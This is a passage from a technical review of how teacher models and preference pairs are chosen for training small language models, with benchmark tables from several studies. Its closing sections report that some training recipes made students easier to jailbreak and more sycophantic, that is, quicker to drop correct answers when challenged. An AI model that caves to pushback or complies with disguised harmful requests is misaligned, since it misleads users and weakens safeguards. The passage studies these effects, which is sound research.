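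Zhang and colleagues tested PerSyn on three general-instruction benchmarks and three math benchmarks. The table gives each student's average over all six. The strongest teacher was Llama 3.1 405B for general instructions and DeepSeek-R1 for math. "Random teachers" means each prompt went to a randomly chosen teacher.

| Student | Strongest teacher | Random teachers | Teacher chosen by CAR | PerSyn |
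|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.5 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.5 | 29.8 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 | 31.8 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

PerSyn beat CAR in 28 of the 30 comparisons on individual benchmarks, by about 1.4 points on average. Choosing teachers at random worked at least as well as using the strongest one, so the strongest teacher is an easy baseline to beat. DeepSeek-R1 was a particularly poor match for such small students. After training on its long reasoning, they often repeated themselves without reaching an answer.

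Here too, the teachers CAR chose beat the strongest teacher with every student, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that its choices were not always good. For Llama 3.2 3B, it chose Qwen2.5 3B Instruct as the teacher of general instructions. That teacher came eighth out of 19 when Xu and colleagues trained the same student on the same collection of responses. The two teams used different reward models and different tests, and either could explain the discrepancy. But a measure can also have a high rank correlation over a whole list and still rank a mediocre teacher first.

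Zhang and colleagues found that students did worse when either quality or learnability was left out of the score, and that the drop was larger without quality. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.4, which gives learnability slightly less weight than quality. They chose this value using students' results on general instructions, so mathematics is the fairer test. PerSyn's lead over CAR was about as large in mathematics as on general instructions.

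The router sent more than 95% of prompts to smaller teachers, but a few needed a teacher capable of long reasoning. When the team reassigned those mathematics prompts to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that model answered only 7.4% of them correctly, and the student's average fell by 1.3%. A compatible teacher is of little use on such prompts if it answers them incorrectly.

### Letting the student write part of the response

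A developer can try to keep a strong but incompatible teacher by changing its responses. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* with TESSY, a method in which the teacher and the student write each response together. The student writes stylistic phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the content that solves the problem.

The two models take turns writing up to 20 tokens. After each turn, a small classifier finds the point where the text changes from style to content or back. TESSY discards everything after that point and gives the other model the next turn. When the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer alone.

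The team used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B, which already had extensive training in reasoning, as the student. They trained copies of the student on responses to the same 80,000 programming questions. The responses came either from the teacher alone or from both models.

| Benchmark | Before training | Teacher's responses | Jointly written responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.1 | 41.3 | 62.9 |
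| LiveCodeBench v6 | 49.6 | 36.6 | 55.4 |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro | 25.4 | 22.1 | 36.7 |
| OJBench (programming contests) | 18.8 | 8.7 | 25.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 60.2 | 55.8 | 59.3 |

The teacher's own responses made the student worse on all of these tests, while the jointly written ones improved its programming scores and left its science score almost unchanged. The teacher still wrote about 78% of the tokens in the joint responses.

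Compatibility alone was not enough. The team also trained the student on responses it had written without help, with the teacher choosing the best of five. These responses should fit the student very well, but its OJBench score fell slightly, to 18.3. Improvement apparently required the teacher's content in a form close to the student's own.

Huang and colleagues attribute the harm from the teacher's responses to differences in style, but the responses' length may account for some of it. GPT-OSS-120B often reasons at great length. On OJBench, its own responses were worse than the joint ones when both were limited to 40,000 tokens, but slightly better when GPT-OSS could use 64,000. The team tested the trained students with a 40,000-token limit, so a student that had learned to reason for as long as GPT-OSS would sometimes have reached the limit before answering.

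The harm also depended on the models. TESSY's advantage over teacher-only data was about 17 points with GPT-OSS as the teacher, but only 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.1 with a large model from the student's own Qwen3 family. A bigger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved a little when trained on GPT-OSS's responses, and so did the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, which had no gains from post-training to lose. A mismatched teacher therefore seems most harmful to a small student that is already well trained.

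### Properties of the data, and family as a default

Miranda and colleagues looked for a more general way to predict student performance from properties of the data. Besides diversity, predictability and judge ratings, they measured the length of prompts and responses. Because many of these measures overlap, the researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into a smaller number. Four combinations accounted for 93.3% of the variation in the measures. This figure reflects how much the measures overlap and doesn't show whether they predict student performance.

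The prediction of student performance was weaker. Miranda and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 80% of their 180 results and tested it on the remaining 36, where it explained about two-thirds of the variation in how much students improved ($R^2 = 0.664$). This is promising for measures that don't require training a student.

But the test may have been easier than the choice a developer faces. The 180 results come from ten teachers, six languages and three repetitions of each combination. If the team split them at random, nearly every result in the test set had a repetition with the same teacher and language in the training set. Results also differed greatly by language, so some of the regression's accuracy could have come from predicting, for example, that students do better in German than in Arabic. A developer choosing a teacher for Arabic needs to know how an untried teacher compares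 with others in Arabic. Holding out all the results for one teacher at a time would have tested whether the regression can predict this.

When a developer knows little about the candidates, Miranda and colleagues recommend a teacher from the student's own family. Such a teacher ranked first or second for three of their four students. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B. Llama models were generally poor teachers in this experiment, even for a Llama student. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a strong teacher from the same family also beat the strongest teacher overall for every student except the Llama one.

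A weakness in the evidence for this default is that Miranda and colleagues' combined score depends partly on how well the untrained student predicts the teacher's responses. A teacher from the same family is likely to score well on that part whether or not the student learns more from it.

Their results also show that a teacher's usefulness does not depend entirely on its match with the student. The rankings of teachers for different students had correlations between 0.57 and 0.87, so a teacher that was good for one student was usually good for the others. Some models are evidently better teachers for almost any student, though compatibility changes the order somewhat.

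### What each predictor costs

Most of these measures save less work than they seem to, because a developer has to collect responses from every candidate before calculating anything.

| Method | Needed from each candidate teacher | Further computation |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | Nothing | None |
| CAR | A sample of responses | A reward model's scores and the student's loss |
| GRACE | Full responses | The student's gradients |
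| Miranda and colleagues' measures | A sample of prompts and responses | Text embeddings, a judge's ratings and the student's loss |
| PerSyn | Responses to 2,500 prompts | Scores for each response, and training a router |
| Small trial run | Enough responses to train on | Training and testing one student per teacher |

Xu and colleagues calculated CAR from 100,000 responses per teacher. CAR combines two averages, so a few thousand responses would probably have given nearly the same ranking. PerSyn needs a separate router for each student and each kind of task, so the extra work is easier to justify for a large dataset. TESSY isn't in the table because it changes the responses instead of predicting which teacher is best. It also increases the compute needed to produce them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their version is slower than it could be.

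*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) proposes choosing the teacher whose opening tokens have the lowest average loss under the pretrained student. Candidates would only have to begin their responses, whereas GRACE needs complete reasoning from every teacher, which can run to thousands of tokens per response. This could take much less compute, but it relies on the same kind of average that was misleading in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment. Opening tokens may also reflect a teacher's style more than the quality of its reasoning.

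A small trial run can take little enough compute to compete with the more elaborate predictors. Alemohammad and colleagues' training runs took about 4 GPU-hours (hours on one processor) each with Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama 3.2 1B, and about 24 each with a 6.9-billion-parameter student. Trying ten teachers would therefore take about 40 GPU-hours with a small student and 240 with the larger one. The main training of Olmo 3 Think 32B took nearly 1.4 million GPU-hours, though on newer processors. For a project of that size, training a few trial students adds a negligible amount of compute, and a predictor is mainly useful for reducing a long list of candidates to the few worth trying.

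## Preference pairs labelled by which model is stronger

Preference training has looser data requirements than SFT, because DPO needs only a difference between two responses. A developer might therefore be able to improve a student model with responses from two models that are both weaker than the student.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call this idea the delta learning hypothesis, because "delta" is their word for the quality gap between the two responses. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, however the developer defines quality. According to the hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$ for the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, that meet two conditions:

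1. The chosen response is no better than what the student can already produce, so SFT on it makes the student worse or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair still improves the student beyond the quality of the chosen response.

This is a claim that such pairs exist. It doesn't imply that every pair with a positive gap helps.

Geng and colleagues first removed from the UltraFeedback dataset every response from a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100. They then trained two students, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (rated 1103) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (rated 1176), with one copy of each trained by SFT on the chosen responses and another by DPO on the pairs. GPT-4 had rated the UltraFeedback responses, so a strong model still contributed to the labels. The second test didn't use GPT-4's ratings. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50,000 prompts, and the team trained it to prefer its own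 answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

| Student and data | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, filtered UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, filtered UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The same responses that harmed the students under SFT helped them slightly under DPO, though the 0.4-point gain in the last row could be due to chance. But when the team reversed the labels in that test, so that the 3B model's answers became the chosen ones, the average fell to 63.2. The direction of the preference therefore seems to matter, as the hypothesis predicts.

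The effect is clearer in the artificial test with bold headings. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the student's heading count from 5.9 to 81.1. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered it to 4.4, because the student learned to copy them. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. DPO taught the student to use more headings but not how many, so a developer who uses similar pairs to get more detail or caution could overshoot in the same way.

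### Matching a recipe that uses strong models

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the student in the Tülu 3 recipe, on their preference pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and the 1.5B version. Generating the chosen responses took about 6% of the computation the original recipe needed.

Some pairs differ in ways that are clearly useful for a student model to learn. One pair answers a question about a girl who brings 30 cupcakes to a class where 24 pupils, a teacher and an assistant are present. The 3B model correctly answered that 4 cupcakes would be left, while the 1.5B model left out the two adults and answered 6. In other pairs, the larger model gave more detail, or explained an answer that the smaller one gave in a single word.

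After training, the student averaged 63.4 over eleven benchmarks, up from 57.2. The official Tülu 3 model, trained by DPO on the original pairs, averaged 63.0. This is a selection of the results:

| Benchmark | Qwen 1.5B (rejected) | Qwen 3B (chosen) | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
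| TruthfulQA | 46.5 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 |
| MATH | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| DROP | 14.1 | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| All eleven | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |

The IFEval results support the hypothesis most clearly, because the student improved by 7.3 points even though both Qwen models followed instructions less well than it did. On MATH, Qwen 3B scored twice as high as the student, so the student may simply have learned from a model that was better at math.

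AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about a third of the total gain and for nearly all of the 0.4-point lead over the official model. Without it, the student still gains 4.3 points, and the two preference datasets both score 66.1. The score of 63.4 is the best of five training runs that differed only in random seed. The Tülu 3 team also chose its model from several runs, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a developer who trains once should expect a slightly lower score.

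The result held with other pairs of models and with another student. Labelling Llama 3.2 3B's responses as better than the 1B model's brought the same student's average to 61.1. Doing the same with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B brought it to 59.3, although the 1.5B model averages 11.4 points less than the student. For the other student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0. The preference data that the Allen Institute had made for that student with much stronger models raised it to 54.8.

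Paying for a judge did not improve the results. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the Qwen pairs with GPT-4o, which reversed about a fifth of the labels, the student averaged 62.9, lower than with the original labels. Most of the drop came from AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favored longer answers.

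### How large the gap should be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, which makes 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair and trained a copy of Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the quality gap between two models was the difference in their average ratings.

The students improved more as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, but widening it further made no difference. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Its chosen responses had a higher average rating than Qwen 3B's (4.44 compared with 3.98), but both datasets had gaps above 0.55, which would explain why they gave such similar results.

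The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to a point. Students trained on chosen responses from the 1.5B model gained less than the gap alone would predict. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the student, better ones added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student. DPO with chosen responses from Qwen 3B even beat SFT on responses from Qwen 72B. (The student had already learned from strong models by SFT, so a second round may have had less to add.)

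Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, Qwen 72B was the chosen model; the rejected model was the 32B in one and the 14B in the other. Models of similar strength produce more mislabelled pairs, but that probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because the dataset that paired 32B with 14B did not lower the student's average.

Geng and colleagues noticed that the student became less likely to produce either response during training on these two datasets. The DPO loss allows this because it falls whenever the rejected response loses more probability than the chosen one. They suggest, but did not test, that when both responses are much better than the student's own, this makes the student less likely to write well. If they are right, a developer with several strong models should pair the best one with a much weaker model rather than with the second best.

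### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. The right answer is yes if the inner product $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle$ is positive or zero, and no otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed list of $d$ parameters. The student and the two teachers answer by the same rule, but with their own parameters $\theta_0$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ in place of $\theta^*$.

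The inputs have no preferred direction, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, the accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

A model with a cosine of 1 is always right, and one with a cosine of 0 is guessing.

For each input, the stronger teacher's answer $y_c$ is the chosen one and the weaker teacher's answer $y_r$ is the rejected one. The training loss is a simplified preference loss without a reference model:

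$$-\big(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

Its gradient for one pair is $-(y_c - y_r)\,x$, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. When the teachers agree, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, the student moves towards the stronger teacher's answer. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

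which is the difference between the two teachers. The part of $v$ that points towards the truth has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however poor both of them are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors.

The student improves at first if the useful part outweighs the errors. Condition C1 in the theorem makes this exact:

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

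Here $N$ measures how far the errors in $v$ point the same way as the student's existing errors. Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 and the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3. The student is then about 80% accurate, and the teachers are about 67% and 60% accurate. The useful signal is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student improves as long as $N$ is below $0.072/0.8 = 0.09$, even though both teachers are clearly worse than the student.

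If the teachers' errors point in random directions, $N$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its standard deviation is about $0.77/\sqrt{d-1}$. Roughly 64% of such teacher pairs would help a student with 10 parameters, about 88% would help one with 100, and practically all would help one with 1,000. The share rises because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the teachers' errors hardly ever reinforce the student's. This result is encouraging because language models have billions of parameters.

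However, the theorem guarantees only that the student improves, and the improvement can be tiny. In the example, with $N$ at zero, the student's cosine can rise only from 0.8 to 0.802, adding about a tenth of a percentage point to its accuracy. Every step towards the truth also adds some of the teachers' errors, and after about twice as much training as it takes to reach that peak, the gain is gone. If training went on indefinitely, the student's accuracy would fall to about 55%, below that of either teacher. DPO has some protection against this, because the constant $\beta$ keeps the student close to its frozen copy and the loss flattens out once a pair is well separated. But the theorem doesn't explain gains as large as the 6.2 points in the Tülu experiment, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that training a language model is more complicated than their setting.

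The assumption that errors are random is also doubtful for language models, which learn from much the same text and probably share many mistakes. Mistakes that both teachers make equally do no harm, because they cancel out in $v$. But when the stronger teacher makes a mistake more often, the pairs present that mistake as an improvement. This happens, for example, when a larger model is easier to trick into unsafe answers.

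### Use in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute used the method at scale to train its Olmo 3 reasoning model, whose technical report appeared in December 2025. The chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from a model about fifty times smaller, which fits the evidence that a wide gap between the two matters. Because Qwen 3 32B was a strong model, this work didn't test whether weak chosen responses are good enough.

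The Olmo 3 team kept using judges to label preference pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team found pairs labelled by a judge and pairs labelled by model size provided complementary signals, with neither strictly better.

### Evidence that absolute quality still matters

Other experiments give more weight to the quality of the responses themselves. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, using about 30,000 pairs per experiment. They drew responses from 17 open models, including the student, and had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rate each response from 0 to 9. They varied one property of the pairs at a time and averaged the student's results over six benchmarks.

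To isolate the effect of absolute quality, they kept the distribution of rating gaps the same and varied the rating of the chosen response. A student trained on pairs whose chosen responses were rated 8 or 9 scored 9.35 points higher than one trained on pairs whose chosen responses were rated 6 or lower. On Arena-Hard the difference was 17.1 points. By this evidence, a pair rated 9 and 7 is much more useful than a pair rated 3 and 1.

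The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains when the chosen responses were well below the student's level, and many responses rated 6 or lower may have been worse than what this student usually wrote. The benchmarks also differ, since He and colleagues relied heavily on tests in which an LLM judge grades open-ended answers. The judge may reward the polish that a student learns from highly rated responses, and the advantage might have been smaller on tests with right answers.

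They also found that pairs two or three points apart worked best, beating pairs one point apart by 1.29 and pairs at least four points apart by 5.42, whereas large gaps did no harm in the 21-pair study. But that study measured the gap between two models' average ratings, and a dataset with an average gap of 0.55 can contain many near ties and a few pairs that are several points apart. In an individual pair with a very wide gap, the rejected response is often so bad that the student would never have written it, so the student gains little from learning to avoid it.

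To compare prompts, He and colleagues had five models answer each one and measured how much the ratings varied. Prompts on which all five did about equally well produced better student models than prompts on which the ratings varied widely. Labelling by model strength is least reliable on these low-variance prompts, because responses of nearly equal quality are the hardest to rank without reading them. A developer who wants to use such prompts probably needs a judge to compare the responses.

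Choosing that judge by its benchmark score would have been a mistake, as it was in the experiments with reward models. He and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 84.0 on RewardBench, with a Skywork reward model that scored 94.3, the highest at the time. The student trained on Llama's ratings did better on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

### Which differences in a pair help

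Two responses to a prompt differ in many ways at once, and only some of the differences have anything to do with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the total difference is useful. They call it the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

In the numerator, $r$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, according to the reward model ArmoRM, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. $p$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the student gives the two responses. A pair scores highly if one response is clearly better but the two are otherwise similar. For example, two solutions that match line by line until one contains an arithmetic error are a nearly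 ideal pair.

Huang and Goyal used the measure to compare ways of building pairs, including a direct test of labelling by model strength. They collected one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B for each of about 60,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, the reward model picked the chosen response. In the other, Gemma's response was always the chosen one because Gemma is the stronger model. A third dataset took both responses from the student, keeping the best and worst of five according to the reward model. The table gives the students' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

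| Student | Before training | Gemma always chosen | Same pairs, reward model's labels | Student's own responses, reward model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 12.6 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 14.2 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 22.8 |

The reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of the pairs, so always choosing Gemma reversed the reward model's label in about 30%. Two students were each tested on four chat measures, and training with Gemma always chosen lowered their scores in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were Llama 2's small gain in the table and Llama 3.2's rise on Arena-Hard from 10.9 to 14.9, which was higher than its score with the reward model's labels.

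Pairing Gemma with Mistral is a harder case for the method than the one Geng and colleagues recommend, because the two models come from different companies and write differently. For example, Gemma used more emojis, and the students trained to prefer its responses picked up the difference. The two smaller Qwen models probably write more alike, so quality would account for a larger share of the difference between their responses.

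Across all the datasets that Huang and Goyal built, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the student's improvement on AlpacaEval, while the reward margin alone correlated at 0.43. The two distance measures, which contain no information about quality, correlated at −0.51 and −0.55, so most of the predictive power seems to come from preferring pairs that are close together. When they picked the pair with the highest DCRM from an existing pool of responses, instead of the pair with the largest reward margin, the students improved further.

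A result from He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In their best mixture, each pair had one response from the student and one from another model, and either could be the chosen one. They then built two datasets with the same proportions, but the student's response was always chosen in one and always rejected in the other. Over three benchmarks, the student averaged 16.9 before any of this training, 29.4 with the mixture, 23.4 when its own responses were always chosen, and 15.9 when they were always rejected. In the last case, DPO lowered the probability of everything the student would normally write, good or bad.

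### One pair of models compared with many

If every chosen response comes from one model and every rejected response from another, the student can lower its loss without learning anything about quality. It only has to recognize which model wrote which response. Curci and colleagues put this into a formula. Take any feature of style, such as the use of headings, that appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the smaller model's. Someone who guesses the chosen response from that feature alone is right with probability

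$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. In 56% of the pairs, only the chosen response has headings, so guessing that the response with headings was chosen is right. In another 38%, both have them or neither does, and a coin toss is right half the time. This gives a total accuracy of 75%. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce this accuracy, because the two models' habits stay the same. The student can also combine many such features, some of which may appear only in mathematics or only in code.

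The labels therefore always favour the stronger model's response, but that response is the better one only about four times in five, if GPT-4o's judgment of the Qwen 2.5 pairs is a fair guide. When a pool of models supplies the responses and a judge labels them, responses from a model that often uses headings are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so headings predict the label much less well. They can still help predict it, since better models may use more headings in general.

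To see whether this matters in practice, Curci and colleagues started from a preference dataset that the Allen Institute made for OLMo 2 1B, with responses from many models and labels from an LLM judge. They kept the prompts but replaced each chosen response with one from Qwen3 4B and each rejected response with one from Qwen3 0.6B. They trained six students on each version of the dataset and tested them on seven benchmarks. They also trained four of the students on responses from four other pairs of models, from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. The table shows the change in each student's average score.

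| Student | Original data | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The original data helped every student more than the Qwen3 pair, which made three of the six worse. The other pairs did much less harm but helped little. The team also tested OLMo 2 1B, the student the Allen Institute had designed the prompts for. Over four benchmarks, it gained 4.80 points from the original data and lost an average of 0.14 from the five pairs, so a mismatch between prompts and students doesn't explain the results.

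Training settings may explain some of the harm in the Qwen3 column, which comes from Curci and colleagues' first experiments. They later found that single-pair data often required a lower learning rate than the original data, and they added lower rates to their subsequent experiments. Geng and colleagues had searched rates down to half the lowest one in those first experiments. But a very low rate changes the student only slightly, so it is better at preventing damage than at producing the original data's gains.

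Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of the pairs, and Gemma 2 27B did so in 87% of its pairs with the 9B version. In the original data, the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs. Length does not fully explain the small gains, because the gains were also small with OLMo 2 models, where the chosen response was longer less than half the time. Of the five model pairings, OLMo 2 32B over 1B did best, with a gain of 0.95 points averaged across the four students. The Gemma pairing, which had the strongest length bias, came second.

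To test style, the team described each response to a set of GSM8K problems by eleven formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols around the final answer. They then tested how well a simple classifier could separate chosen responses from rejected ones using only these features. For a pair of OLMo 2 models, the classifier ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, which the team picked as an extreme case, it did so 100% of the time. The paper doesn't report the same test for the original data, so it is hard to say how unusual these figures are.

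The training records fit the same explanation. The students learned to rank the single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original data, but improved much less on the benchmarks. If the pairs were easy to rank because of a large difference in quality, one would expect the benchmark scores to rise as well. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the explanation directly by removing the stylistic differences and training again.

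Instead they used more models, sorting nine into three tiers by their scores on GSM8K, IFEval and the programming benchmark MBPP. They always chose the response from the higher tier, so responses from the middle tier were chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. This is the simplest form of labelling by benchmark score, and it gave better results than the average single pair of models for three of the four students.

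Most of that improvement came from IFEval, which was also one of the benchmarks used for the sorting. With IFEval excluded, mixing the nine models beat the average single pair for only two of the students, by about 0.4 points each. Differences this small mean little on tests like HumanEval, where a single problem changes the score by 0.6 points. Most of the nine models were also new, so some of the gain may come from which models were used rather than how many. When the team mixed only the seven models from the earlier pairs, the gains over the average pair ranged from −0.04 to 0.39 points. Using a variety of models may well help, but using a good judge appears to help more.

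None of this explains why Geng and colleagues got such different results from the same method. On IFEval, TruthfulQA, MATH and GSM8K, their OLMo-2-7B student gained about six points from Qwen 2.5 pairs, while the OLMo 2 1B student gained half a point from Qwen3 pairs on nearly the same tests. Their students were larger. Their chosen responses were also shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777), so a student could not fit the pairs just by writing longer responses. Either difference could matter, and no one has yet varied them separately.

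A developer can check for the shortcut before training by counting how often the chosen response is the longer one, or by fitting a classifier to a few formatting features. Both checks take very little computation. If either length or the classifier separates chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly, the student can too. Using models from the middle of a family on both sides, for example by preferring a 7B model to a 1.5B one and a 32B model to the 7B one, would make the shortcut less reliable without extra computation. The labels still wouldn't depend on the responses themselves, as a judge's labels do.

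## Qualities of an aligned response that the score leaves out

Even if the first three premises hold, so that a high-scoring model writes better responses and the student learns more from them, the fourth can still fail because the student may gain something the developer did not want. A benchmark average measures a few skills, but SFT trains the student to imitate everything in the teacher's responses, and DPO teaches it every consistent difference between the chosen responses and the rejected ones. In several experiments, students scored higher on benchmarks after training but were easier to manipulate or quicker to give up a correct answer.

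### What pairs labelled by model strength did to safety

Geng and colleagues ran six safety benchmarks on the students they had trained with pairs labelled by model size. Three measure how often a model refuses unsafe requests, and three measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The table shows these results beside the average over the eleven ordinary benchmarks. Higher is better in every column.

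| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Benchmark average | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Student models that did better on the ordinary benchmarks were easier to jailbreak. A developer who kept the dataset with the highest average score would have chosen the one that lowered jailbreak resistance by 15.4 points.

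The refusal scores barely moved, so they would have given little warning. For the Qwen 3B pairs, the average held steady although the student's score rose by 2.9 points on one refusal benchmark and fell from 98.8 to 96.2 on another, HarmBench. The share of HarmBench requests that the student failed to refuse roughly tripled, from 1.2% to 3.8%.

Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned this weakness from the difference between the two Qwen models. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version, with a resistance score of 57.6 against 71.1, so the student may have learned from the pairs to treat lower resistance as an improvement. This explanation fits the results, since the largest drop came from the only pair of models in which the chosen model was less resistant.

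The other two pairs fit this explanation less well. Llama 3B is more resistant than Llama 1B (80.5 against 74.4), so preferring its responses should have made the student safer, but the student's resistance fell by 8.1 points. On one of the three jailbreak benchmarks, Llama 3B leads Llama 1B by 8 points, yet the student's score fell from 87.7 to 73.0. Qwen 1.5B is also more resistant than Qwen 0.5B, and the student trained on that pair lost 0.9 points. The difference in resistance between the paired models may explain why one dataset did the most harm, but it can't explain why resistance fell with all of them.

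Their second explanation is that all four datasets share the Tülu 3 prompts. If those prompts rarely bring out a useful difference in safety between two models, we shouldn't expect training on the responses to improve safety. That would explain a lack of improvement better than it would explain a decline. It also doesn't explain why safety fell by 0.9 points with one pair of models and 15.4 with another when the prompts were the same. Geng and colleagues did not repeat the training with other prompts, and they leave open how to choose prompts and pairs that make a student safer.

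The order of the rows suggests another possibility. Preference data of this kind may make a student model more likely to give full answers, and so more likely to comply with disguised requests. Four datasets are too few to establish this. If this is right, the gain in benchmark scores comes with some loss of resistance to such requests, whichever models supply the responses.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

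In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied whether labelling by model strength also affects sycophancy. They began with Olmo 3 7B Instruct, for which the Allen Institute had published the training data and the model at each stage of training. The preference data has about 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B's response is preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

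To measure sycophancy, the team asked a model a multiple-choice question from MMLU and then disputed its correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. The team used eleven versions of the challenge with the same 1,000 questions. All 49 models in the study had initially answered these questions correctly, so lack of knowledge can't explain the switches.

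| Model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% |
| then DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| then DPO on the Qwen3 32B over 0.6B pairs only | 38.1% |
| then DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| then DPO on the Qwen3 pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| then more SFT, on the chosen responses | 21.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% |
| then DPO on the original judged pairs | 7.0% |
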